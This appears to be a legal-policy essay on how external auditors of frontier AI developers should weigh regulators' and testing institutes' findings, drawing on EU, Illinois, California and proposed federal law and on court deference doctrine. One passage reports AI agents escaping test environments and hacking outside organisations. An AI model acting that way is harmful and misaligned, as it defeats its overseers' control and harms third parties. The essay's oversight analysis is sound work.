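# How external auditors of AI developers should treat a regulator's technical findings

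## Auditors, regulators and safety cases: who does what

Companies that build the most capable AI models now let outside bodies check some of their safety work, and a few laws will soon require them to. An external auditor is independent of the developer and uses non-public information to check its safety claims and practices. Public bodies examine the same models. Some have legal power over developers and others only run tests, but either kind may have reported on a model before the auditor starts work. Few AI laws or scholars address how much weight an auditor should give these official findings. Much of the answer has to come from fields where bodies have reviewed each other's work for longer, above all the courts' review of government agencies.

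Suppose a developer wants to release a new model, and its safety case quotes a government institute's conclusion that the model cannot break into a company network without human help. The institute had the model try this 200 times on a simulated network, and it failed every time. The auditor reads the test report and doubts the conclusion, because the institute stopped each run after an hour and tested a version two months older than the one up for release. The auditor could still print the institute's conclusion, replace it with its own estimate, or follow the institute despite the doubt.

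### What a safety case contains

A safety case sets out, step by step, the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The form developed in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people question whether following design rules was enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) applies it to AI and sketches an example. The example's top-level claim is about an outcome, namely that the model does not pose unacceptable risk, defined as a probability of one in ten million (10⁻⁷) or more per year that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths.

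The argument is a hierarchy of smaller claims that together imply the main claim. The sketch uses an "inability argument": the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it crosses none of a list of capability red lines. Evidence supports the argument, for instance evaluation results with the script that produced them, and reports from outside testers. A safety case also has a scope, which in the sketch is a model that anyone with a free online account can use, with monitoring in place. The sketch leaves a margin for a year of better prompts and tools and for some further training, and the developer must write a new case once the model exceeds that margin.

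The developer writes the safety case, usually ahead of a major decision. An internal team or an outside body reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator uses it to decide. Sometimes one body does both, as when a nuclear regulator reviews the case and grants the licence. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, so a gap between the evidence and the claim counts against the developer. In the example, the evidence is 200 failed runs and the claim is "cannot break in".

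Buhl and colleagues acknowledge critics' argument that safety cases create a false sense of assurance, because good ones are hard to write and review and there is little empirical evidence that they work. Quoting a government result can add to the false assurance, because a reader may think the government institute approved the whole case when it ran only one test.

### The regulator, the testing institute and the auditor

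A regulator is a public body with legal power over developers. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, has the widest powers of the bodies considered here. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, which gives the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, the Office may evaluate a model itself when the provider's documents are not enough to show whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the provider gives its own employees. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers do. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*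 page, the Commission may request mitigation if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

So far the Office has used the lighter of these powers. They took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against the two companies, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations that summer. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in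 *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. An auditor can learn from a request for information what worries the regulator, but the request contains no finding about the model.

A regulator's finding may be provisional, and an auditor who quotes a provisional finding as settled fact has misread it. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures based on a prima facie finding, meaning one that appears correct at first sight.

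American states have taken a different approach. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the state's emergency management agency receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of risk assessments. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million on a first violation and $3 million on later ones. The Act's provisions on developers give neither office the power to test a model. California's frontier AI law of 2025 is similar, with the Office of Emergency Services receiving reports and the Attorney General suing. State agencies may therefore know a good deal about whether a developer followed its procedures but have little first-hand knowledge of what its model can do.

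A testing institute is a government body that evaluates models but has no legal power over their developers. The main examples are the UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science and technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency NIST. Developers give them access by agreement. Neither government set up its institute with the power to demand a model, fine a company or block a release, so an auditor who sets aside one of their findings breaks no law.

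The roles of the institute and the regulator can overlap. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run an evaluation on its behalf, and their measurements become part of the regulator's file. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider contracts with the provider over at least the previous 12 months, which could count against a firm that has recently audited the same developer.

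External auditors are private bodies, for profit or not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes their task as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of systems and practices against relevant standards. It grades audits on four assurance levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company, which nobody can yet do in practice. Auditors get access through a contract, or through a statute that requires the developer to hire one. California has passed laws on standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and on a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. An IVO is a private auditor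 that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems, and its licence gives it standing but does not make it a regulator.

Financial incentives also matter here. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators worry about saying things that would lose them future access to a company. Auditors would presumably feel the same pressure when handling a regulator's findings, because accepting a favourable finding pleases the client, and so does disputing an unfavourable one.

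### Four kinds of official finding

A technical finding is an official statement of fact, inference or prediction about a model or its safeguards. Government reports often mix these statements with judgements that a risk is acceptable. The example includes one statement of each kind.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | In 200 runs of up to an hour, the model never broke into the simulated network | A miscount, a faulty test network, or a repeat of the test with a different result |
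| Inference from measurements | The model cannot break into a network like this without human help | Success in longer runs, with better tools, or on the newer version |
| Prediction | Criminals will not use the released model for such break-ins in the coming year | Events after release |
| Judgement that a risk is acceptable | The remaining risk is low enough to allow release | No test; only an argument about how much risk people should bear |

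The institute may have counted correctly and still have drawn too strong a conclusion. If the runs are independent and alike, zero successes in *n* runs give 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*, or 1.5 per cent for 200 runs. The institute's result is therefore consistent with a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries, and an attacker who launches a thousand runs with such a model should expect about ten break-ins. A prediction also requires assumptions about people, such as who will use the model and how hard they will try to get round its safeguards.

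The judgement that a risk is acceptable differs from the rest because two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about it. Evidence can show whether a model stays under the sketch's limit of one in ten million a year, but not whether the limit should be one in ten million or one in a million. Illinois draws the line for "catastrophic" at a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Buhl and colleagues have in mind harm on the order of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars. A model whose worst plausible accident would kill 200 people could be catastrophic by the first standard and not the second, even if everyone agreed about what it can do. Setting such a limit is a choice about who bears which risks for whose benefit, and in a democracy that choice belongs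 to legislatures and the agencies they charge with it. An auditor's technical skill gives it no special claim to make that choice.

Official phrases often combine several kinds of claim. The AI Act's "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk contains an inference about the model, a prediction about harm and, in the word "serious", a judgement of how much harm matters. An auditor has to separate these parts before it can say which one it doubts.

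### Accepting, revising and deferring

An auditor accepts a finding when it has examined the grounds and agrees with the finding enough to use it. It revises a finding when it puts a different statement in the audit report. In the example, that might be the narrower statement that there were no break-ins within an hour on the older version. Revision changes only the audit, since an auditor cannot quash a public body's finding. An auditor defers when it doubts a finding but relies on it anyway because of who made it.

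Dotan (2019), writing on administrative law, distinguishes two kinds of deference. Both involve what he calls content-independent considerations, meaning reasons that come from the source of a decision and not from its merits. In "disagreement deference", the person deferring weighs those reasons together with all the others. In "avoidance deference", those reasons come in earlier and affect how the person sees everything else. In an audit, disagreement deference produces a sentence like "our own estimate is higher, but we have followed the institute". Under avoidance deference, the auditor may never make an estimate because it trusts the institute's name. Its report will then read exactly as if it had assessed the finding and accepted it, and a regulator who takes the audit for a second opinion will count one test twice.

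How closely the auditor examines a finding is a separate choice. Lawyers call the rule for how wrong a finding must be before a reviewer may set it aside a standard of review. At one end is fresh review (*de novo*), where the reviewer decides the question again from the evidence and gives the earlier finding no weight. In the middle is sufficiency review, where the reviewer checks whether the finding has adequate support and reasoning without deciding the question again. At the other end is binding acceptance, where the reviewer takes the finding as given. In the example, an auditor using fresh review runs its own break-in tests on the new version, while one using sufficiency review reads the institute's report and checks whether 200 one-hour runs support the words "cannot break in".

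Courts use finer degrees of deference. The legal scholar Paul Daly, in *A Theory of Deference in Administrative Law*, proposes three standards. Under correctness the court may substitute its own judgement; under unreasonableness it must defer; under manifest unreasonableness it must defer a great deal. Sufficiency review can also be strict or lax. Daly's *Divided by a Common Concept?* (2023) explains that, since a 2019 ruling, Canadian courts have looked for reasons that an agency gave at the time and that deal with the main arguments before it. Good reasons constructed afterwards are not enough. By that standard, the auditor would fault the finding if the institute's report gave no reason for choosing an hour, even if an hour turned out to be plenty.

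### Deference by authority and by knowledge

An auditor may defer to a finding because the law gives the decision to the body that made it (deference by authority), or give the finding weight because that body is better placed to know (deference by knowledge). This follows Daly's distinction between doctrinal deference, which allocates the power to make binding decisions, often within limits such as reasonableness, and epistemic deference, which gives weight to another's decision. Daly finds both in an American case in which a headteacher suspended a student over a banner that seemed to praise cannabis. The Supreme Court deferred doctrinally when it held that a headteacher may punish speech that one could reasonably view as promoting illegal drugs, and epistemically when it gave weight to this headteacher's reading of the banner.

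Deference by knowledge is narrower than Daly's epistemic deference, which covers giving weight for any reason. Daly's theory concerns courts and is confined to powers that come from statute, so applying it to auditors is an inference. Still, it seems fairly clear that a testing institute without statutory power makes no decision that the auditor must treat as binding, and that the auditor should give its findings weight only for the knowledge behind them.

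The two grounds also differ when a body makes a mistake. Expertise may be one reason why a legislature gave an agency the power to decide, and Daly lists it alongside complexity, democratic legitimacy and procedural legitimacy. But once the agency has that power, a decision that is somewhat wrong still binds if it is reasonable. When a decision is given weight because of the body's knowledge, each flaw the reviewer finds reduces that weight.

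The body with the most authority over AI may not be the one that knows the most about it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its enforcement work and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Fitzhenry and Canaparo (2026) argue that even judges need not defer to agencies for their greater knowledge, because the gap is small enough for judges to close. If they are right, the argument should apply more strongly to auditors who employ people to test models for a living. It applies less well where the gap comes from access, as when a regulator has examined the weights and the auditor has not.

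The auditor in the example has no reason to doubt the institute's count, so it can accept the 200 failures. But it knows something about the newer version that the institute did not, so it has little reason to defer to the words "cannot break in" and good grounds to revise them. If a statute had set the limit of acceptable risk, the auditor would apply that limit even if it disagreed with it.

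## What current AI laws let an auditor do with official findings

None of the AI statutes and bills discussed here contains a rule on how an external auditor should treat a regulator's technical finding. For example, no clause makes the institute's words "cannot break in" binding on an auditor or sets out when to reject them. The laws do specify who hires the auditor, what question the audit answers, what the auditor may read and who receives the report. In practice, those rules determine whether an auditor has to form a view on an official finding and whether anyone in government learns of a disagreement.

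The table compares the main regimes. SB 315 is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and the FRONTIER Act is a bill in the US Congress.

| Regime | Who hires the reviewer | What the reviewer examines | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The developer | Compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks | The developer, which sends a redacted copy to the state |
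| California SB 813, designation rules due by 2028 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | No rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | A general-purpose model and its provider's compliance | The Commission |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer | Compliance with the developer's own framework | The developer, which sends a redacted copy to federal officials |
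| FRONTIER Act, independent verification | The developer, from a list of licensed firms | Whether the developer's safety measures are adequate | The Commerce Department and the developer at the same time |

### Illinois: a yearly audit of compliance

Earlier laws mostly left developers to assess and describe their own risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) puts California's and New York's frontier AI laws and parts of the EU's AI Act in this group, and treats the Illinois audit as a significant new step. Neither California nor New York law has a similar audit requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

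Large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, affiliates included. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, so it should be able to question a test, not just read about it.

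Under the Act that the Illinois General Assembly passed, the auditor must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. That section requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, to follow it, and to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. An auditor can often answer this narrow question about compliance without deciding what the model can do. If the framework commits the developer to outside testing before each release, for example, the auditor checks whether the institute tested the model and whether the developer dealt with the result as the framework requires. Whether each run should have lasted longer than an hour matters only if the framework set a standard for the tests.

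The auditor does have to consider technical questions, because another part of Section 10 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the yearly audit covers Section 10. If the developer's release report states that the model cannot break into company networks and cites the institute, the auditor has to consider whether that statement misleads readers. To judge that, the auditor needs to look at the 200 runs, the one-hour limit and the older version.

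The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that repeated a government institute's conclusion would have a good claim to this exemption, at least until someone pointed out a problem with the conclusion. An auditor that thinks the conclusion is wrong could therefore still report that the developer complied. The Act lists what the audit report must include and does not forbid additions, so the auditor may also record its doubt. After that, the developer will find it harder to repeat the conclusion in good faith.

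The Act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase comes from financial auditing, where professional standards cover the use of other experts' work. Under the usual principle, called reliance, auditors can use another body's work as evidence but remain responsible for their own conclusions. In the example, an auditor could use the institute's count of 200 failures if it had good reason to trust the count, but would still be responsible for the audit's conclusion. This is an inference from the phrase. The Act names no particular standard, and AI auditing has no rules as settled as those for company accounts.

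An Illinois auditor can see more of an official finding than the public can. It has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. If the developer holds the institute's full test report, the auditor can probably insist on seeing it, because the auditor needs the report to judge the developer's statements. But the right covers only materials the developer has. If only the institute has the logs of the 200 runs, the auditor can ask for them, but the institute may refuse.

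Two state offices, the emergency management agency and the Attorney General, learn of the audit through the developer. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to both offices. The offices may ask for access to the report, but the developer's redactions still apply. Permitted grounds for redaction include trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. An auditor's detailed reasons for thinking that a model can break into networks could fall under cybersecurity, and the state would then see, in their place, a note describing what was removed and why. The Act exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected the state to hold one sometimes, but the Act does not require developers to provide one.

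The audit report must describe the audit's methodology and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed, so an auditor that took the 200 failures from the institute without repeating any runs should say so there. If the developer redacts that passage, readers may not realize that the audit and the institute's report rest on the same test, and may count it twice.

By 1 January 2029, and every year after that, Illinois's emergency management agency must also report on safety incidents and anything else it considers relevant to frontier model safety. The incident information will be anonymous and aggregated, so an auditor could use it to learn how often incidents happen in general but could rarely tie it to the model under audit.

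### California: designated verifiers and voluntary audits

California will designate auditors but will not require developers to hire one. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), which became law on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating IVOs. Applicants must show that they are competent and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. A companion measure, AB 1405, covers registration of AI auditors, and designation under SB 813 is a further step for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Earlier drafts of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 passed, but the final version dropped that condition.

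A developer that hires an IVO may pay it at market rates, again without tying the fee to the result. The law defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft defined it as an assessment of whether a model meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Under that draft, an auditor could hardly have avoided asking whether the institute's finding was right, but now it can often complete a covered audit without doing so. Developers can still hire an IVO for a fuller review, such as a review of a whole safety case, where the finding would matter more.

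SB 813 contains no rule on who receives an audit report. Each year the IVO must send the agency and the Legislature a summary of its standards and methods and describe any changes in its governance or funding. It need not report its conclusions about any model. The state could therefore license an IVO for years without learning that it had rejected several government findings. The summary of methods would be a natural place to explain how the IVO treats such findings, and the agency could ask for that explanation when it writes its rules.

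SB 813's clause on duplication instructs the agency on how to design the designation scheme. The agency must, as far as practicable, let reports, assessments and audits prepared for "substantially similar requirements" count under SB 813, if they also meet SB 813's own requirements. The clause does not permit an IVO to replace its own judgement with someone else's, including an official body's. Whether earlier work counts depends on its content, whoever did it. A compliance audit done for Illinois could fit the clause fairly well. The institute's break-in test fits poorly, because the institute ran it by agreement with the developer and no law required it.

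The law is clearer about the weight of an audit in court. Under SB 813 as enacted, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". An early draft would have made certification by a private body an affirmative defence, which a developer could raise to defeat a claim for damages. A later draft would have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, leaving the injured person to prove otherwise.

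That clause covers audits, and no similar clause covers regulators' findings, but it still affects an auditor that relies on such a finding. Suppose criminals use the released model to break into a hospital's network and the hospital sues. Quoting the institute in an audit would not make its conclusion binding on the court, and the hospital's lawyers could point to the one-hour limit and the older version. The auditor would therefore want a record of why it accepted the finding. Such records also matter to the agency, because its procedures for suspending or ending a designation must take account of failure to keep adequate documentation.

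A non-binding state report of 16 November 2026 goes further and describes a scheme with licensed IVOs, unredacted findings for regulators, and emergency shutdown orders subject to court review. The state would see where an IVO and a testing institute disagreed and why, which SB 813 does not guarantee. A shutdown order would also rest on an official finding with legal force, which auditors in California do not currently encounter. An IVO could still doubt the finding, but the developer would have to obey the order unless a court lifted it.

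### European Union: evaluations by or for the Commission

Before it asks for access to a model, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. An alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that the AI Act set up, can also lead to an evaluation of systemic risk. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation.

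Under the 2026 implementing regulation, the European Commission can choose experts from a standing list drawn up after an open call, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use the EU's ordinary procurement procedure. A provider may object, with reasons, that an expert does not meet the criteria. The Commission may end an appointment if serious doubts arise about the expert's independence or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

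These experts are not auditors of the Commission but work for it, and the Commission chooses them and decides what the evaluation is for. The regulation calls them independent, but this means independent of AI providers, judged by shared ownership, staff, resources and contracts. Article 92 does not provide for an auditor who would examine the Commission's own test on someone else's behalf and be free to conclude that the test was wrong.

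An external auditor working for the provider may find both an expert's report and a Commission finding in the same safety case. If the Commission's finding rests on the expert's break-in test, the auditor should count the two as evidence from one test, not as independent confirmation. The expert's report may still help by describing the test set-up in more detail than the finding does.

Only the provider may answer the Commission's preliminary findings, so an external auditor who doubts them has no procedure of its own. But the provider can attach the auditor's work as evidence. The written answer may run to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. If the Commission had found that a model could break into networks, for example, a suitable annex would be an auditor's repeat of the test on the current version, with its logs. The information must be correct, complete and not misleading, which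 should discourage a provider from attaching only the favourable runs. The provider can also ask to see the Commission's file, subject to confidentiality rules.

The Commission need not consider evidence that arrives after its deadline, which can be as short as three weeks. That is enough time to read a test report and find its weak points, but it may be too little to rebuild a test network and repeat several hundred runs. Before the deadline passes, a provider can ask for more time if it gives good reasons and the delay does not harm the investigation.

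The Commission can also close its proceedings if it decides that it has no grounds to act. An auditor who finds such a decision in a safety case should be careful with it, because the Commission may reopen the case if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The decision reflects what the Commission knew about the model at the time, so an auditor who has better information or is reviewing a changed model has reason to examine the issue again.

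Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Court of Justice of the European Union has unlimited jurisdiction over the Commission's fines and may cancel, reduce or increase them. An auditor cannot change a fine, though its disagreement can persuade the Commission or the Court to do so. The Commission's decision stands until one of them changes it.

The Act does not require providers of general-purpose models to hire an external auditor. The closest provision is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show compliance. Signatories agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test models with systemic risk. They may skip external evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is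 acceptable. Signatories send any evaluators' reports to the AI Office with their own report on the model.

An external evaluator under the Code has a smaller task than an auditor reviewing a safety case. It tests a model for particular risks, as the testing institute in the example did. The Code's provisions on these evaluators cover their qualifications and access, but not how much weight they should give the AI Office's findings. An evaluator that runs its own test has little need for those findings, except to learn which risks to test for. A reviewer of the full safety case has to work out how the evaluator's results and the AI Office's findings fit together.

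### United States: a voluntary accord and a bill

At the federal level, the White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. It provides for an external auditor who reports to a committee of the company's board, not to a regulator. If that auditor concludes that a government institute tested the wrong version, the institute may not find out, since the company has little reason to pass on the criticism if the finding favours the company. The institute could then go on reporting the flawed result to other readers instead of correcting it.

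The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would make outside review compulsory and send much of it to the government. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead the bill. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later step as of 9 September 2026. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Although it is not law, the bill comes closer than any enacted AI law to dealing with disagreement between an auditor and the state.

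The proposed FRONTIER Act would create two reviews. Large developers, those with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years, would need a yearly compliance audit much like the Illinois one. Very large developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, the auditor would certify that a company follows its own framework, and the IVO would assess whether the framework is good enough. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin describes the bill as aimed at a "handful of companies".

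The IVO would need technical findings to judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. It would need a view on whether the model can break into networks, how likely criminals are to use it that way, and what the damage would be. Under the bill, the IVO would also make part of the judgement about acceptable risk. Congress would set the principle that benefits must outweigh risks, and the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would set minimum requirements for assessments, but the IVO, a private firm, would weigh the benefits and risks in each case.

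The bill has no rule on whether an IVO may rely on an official finding, but several of its provisions would affect the decision. The IVO's lead assessor must certify that the report is accurate and omits no material information. An IVO that used the institute's conclusion while doubting it would probably have to disclose the doubt, since a reader would want to know. An IVO may also hire specialists for parts of an assessment but remains fully responsible for their work. This provision does not directly cover a government institute, which is not a subcontractor, but it would be odd for an IVO to have no responsibility for a test result it copied when it is fully responsible for tests it commissions.

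The licence rules push the IVO to do its own checks. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if models that the IVO verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation. An IVO can avoid this if it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and the failure happened because the developer did not apply it. There is no exception for an IVO that trusted a government test. If a model turned out to be able to break into networks, an IVO that had adopted the words "cannot break in" could lose its licence, while one that had tested longer runs and reported the danger could keep it.

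The rules on lawsuits, by contrast, give IVOs some reason to follow official advice. Licensed IVOs would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. An IVO that acted in line with its legal duties and with the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines and recommendations could not, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct. An IVO would therefore be protected if it followed an official recommendation on, for example, how long a break-in test should run. A finding about a particular model is not a recommendation, but the Under Secretary could make it one by advising IVOs to use it. The effect should be modest, because an IVO that openly departed from official advice and gave its reasons would be hard to accuse of wilful misconduct, and the injured person would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

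An IVO would also have to file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that new information, new capabilities or changes to the model have invalidated an earlier finding of acceptable mitigation. If it had relied on the institute's test of the older version, and the newer version's break-in to the simulated network overturned that finding, the IVO would have a week to report it, even if the institute had not withdrawn its own conclusion. Regular assessment reports would be due at least every six months. Unlike in Illinois, the auditor would send both kinds of report directly to the Commerce Department, at the same time as to the developer. The department could also ask for the unredacted report and the material behind it.

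The Under Secretary could also check a private reviewer's work by ordering a new assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". The bill gives an IVO no matching power to make a government body repeat its test, so an IVO that doubted a government result would have to run the test itself or explain why it could not.

The strongest official finding in the bill is the Secretary of Commerce's finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which would let the Secretary suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would have to put the finding and its factual basis in writing. If the Secretary has published relevant methods, a technical assessment applying them would have to accompany the finding. In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, before making the full finding. A final order would last up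 to 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. It could later challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which may set the order aside only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. This is a form of sufficiency review, so the court would not decide afresh how dangerous the model is. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly took part with them in the restricted activity, so an IVO that merely reported a different view of the risk would not break it. The developer could use that report at the hearing or in an application to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer such an application within 14 days.

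An IVO that determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would also have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. If the Secretary then made an official finding based on the referral, a later auditor would see two bodies in agreement, although both might be relying on the same runs. The Secretary's written statement of the factual basis should let the auditor find out whether they were.

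Federal law could also displace state audits. Illinois's emergency management agency must designate federal laws or guidance with substantially equivalent or stricter requirements, including independent audits, and a developer may then comply with those instead. Illinois defers here to federal requirements but not to federal findings about a model. The FRONTIER Act would go further by barring states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over third-party auditing. It would probably preempt the Illinois audit duty, though lawyers could argue over whether a duty enacted before the federal law counts as new. California's scheme for designating IVOs would have a better chance of surviving because SB 813 doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit.

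## Why courts defer to regulators on technical facts, and whether auditors should

The FRONTIER Act tests whether a suspension order is "arbitrary" or "capricious". It takes this test from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how American courts review federal agencies. Judges have applied the test for decades to official findings on car crashes, nuclear waste and air pollution, and European judges have developed a comparable one for the European Commission's decisions. These tests don't bind auditors, so whether an auditor should borrow them depends on why judges defer to regulators.

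### Reasons that connect the facts to the choice

Justice Byron White gave the leading account of the American test in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). The case concerned airbags and automatic seatbelts, which protect people in a car without any action on their part. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year, and the government required manufacturers to fit one or the other. NHTSA expected airbags in 60 per cent of new cars. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent, mostly of a kind that owners could easily detach and leave off. NHTSA decided that it could no longer predict enough extra safety to justify a cost of about $1 billion, and withdrew the requirement.

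The Supreme Court held that NHTSA had not justified the withdrawal. Under White's test, judges may not substitute their own judgement for the agency's, but the agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency normally fails this test if it relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to be explained by its expertise. NHTSA had not considered simply requiring airbags. According to White, it had also overlooked that people have to fasten a manual belt on every trip, while a detachable automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it.

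American judges, like Canadian ones, may not uphold a decision for a reason the agency never gave, although they will accept an unclear explanation if they can follow the agency's reasoning. The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA instead of ordering airbags, and the agency could reconsider and then keep or amend the requirement. A finding that fails this test may therefore still be true.

### The Court at its most deferential

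Eighteen days earlier, the same Court had approved a much shakier prediction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to consider the environmental effects of each power plant it licensed, including the effects of the waste. It put standard figures for the whole fuel cycle in one table, which its licensing boards used in every case. For long-term storage of the most dangerous waste, the NRC assumed that nothing would escape once the waste was sealed in a salt bed deep underground. Nobody had yet built such a store. The NRC admitted that water might get in, and it called the evidence that it would find a suitable site "tentative but favorable". The Natural Resources Defense Council sued, and a federal appeals court ruled that the table unlawfully kept this uncertainty out of individual licensing decisions.

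In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), all eight justices who took part disagreed with the appeals court. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave three reasons. First, the NRC had made the assumption for a limited purpose. Second, the zero was one figure in a table that leaned towards caution elsewhere, since the NRC had assumed that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the store was sealed. Third, the NRC was "making predictions, within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science", and there a reviewing court "must generally be at its most deferential".

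Later judges mostly quote the point about the frontiers of science, but the other two reasons matter more to an auditor, because they may no longer apply once a developer cites the finding in a safety case. Suppose the institute meant its 200 short runs as a first screening, and the developer cites them as proof that the model is incapable of break-ins. The developer is then using the finding beyond its limited purpose. If the developer also quotes the institute's most optimistic figure and omits the cautious ones beside it, the finding is no longer balanced either.

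The NRC had earned some of this deference by being open about what it did not know. It had listed the ways the store might fail, including geological faults, a meteor strike and people digging into it, and its staff had modelled the flow of contaminated water. No party seriously disputed that zero release was the most likely outcome. O'Connor first treated the zero-release assumption as a scientific determination, but in summing up she called it "a policy judgment". Auditors would want to know which it was, because they can test only a scientific determination.

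In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that when experts disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts, even if a judge finds the other side more persuasive. The Army Corps of Engineers was building a dam in Oregon, and its opponents argued that two new documents about the dam's effects obliged the Corps to write another environmental study. They wanted judges to decide the question afresh, but the Court refused because answering it required technical expertise. The Court added that an agency need not reopen its analysis whenever new information appears, but must consider whether the information is significant.

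Emily Hammond (2024), in *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, points out that the Court carefully reviewed the scientific studies and the agency's reasoning before upholding the Corps's decision. Under the Court's approach, the institute would not have to withdraw its finding each time the developer updated the model, but someone would still have to ask whether the update affected break-ins.

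### The objection to extra deference

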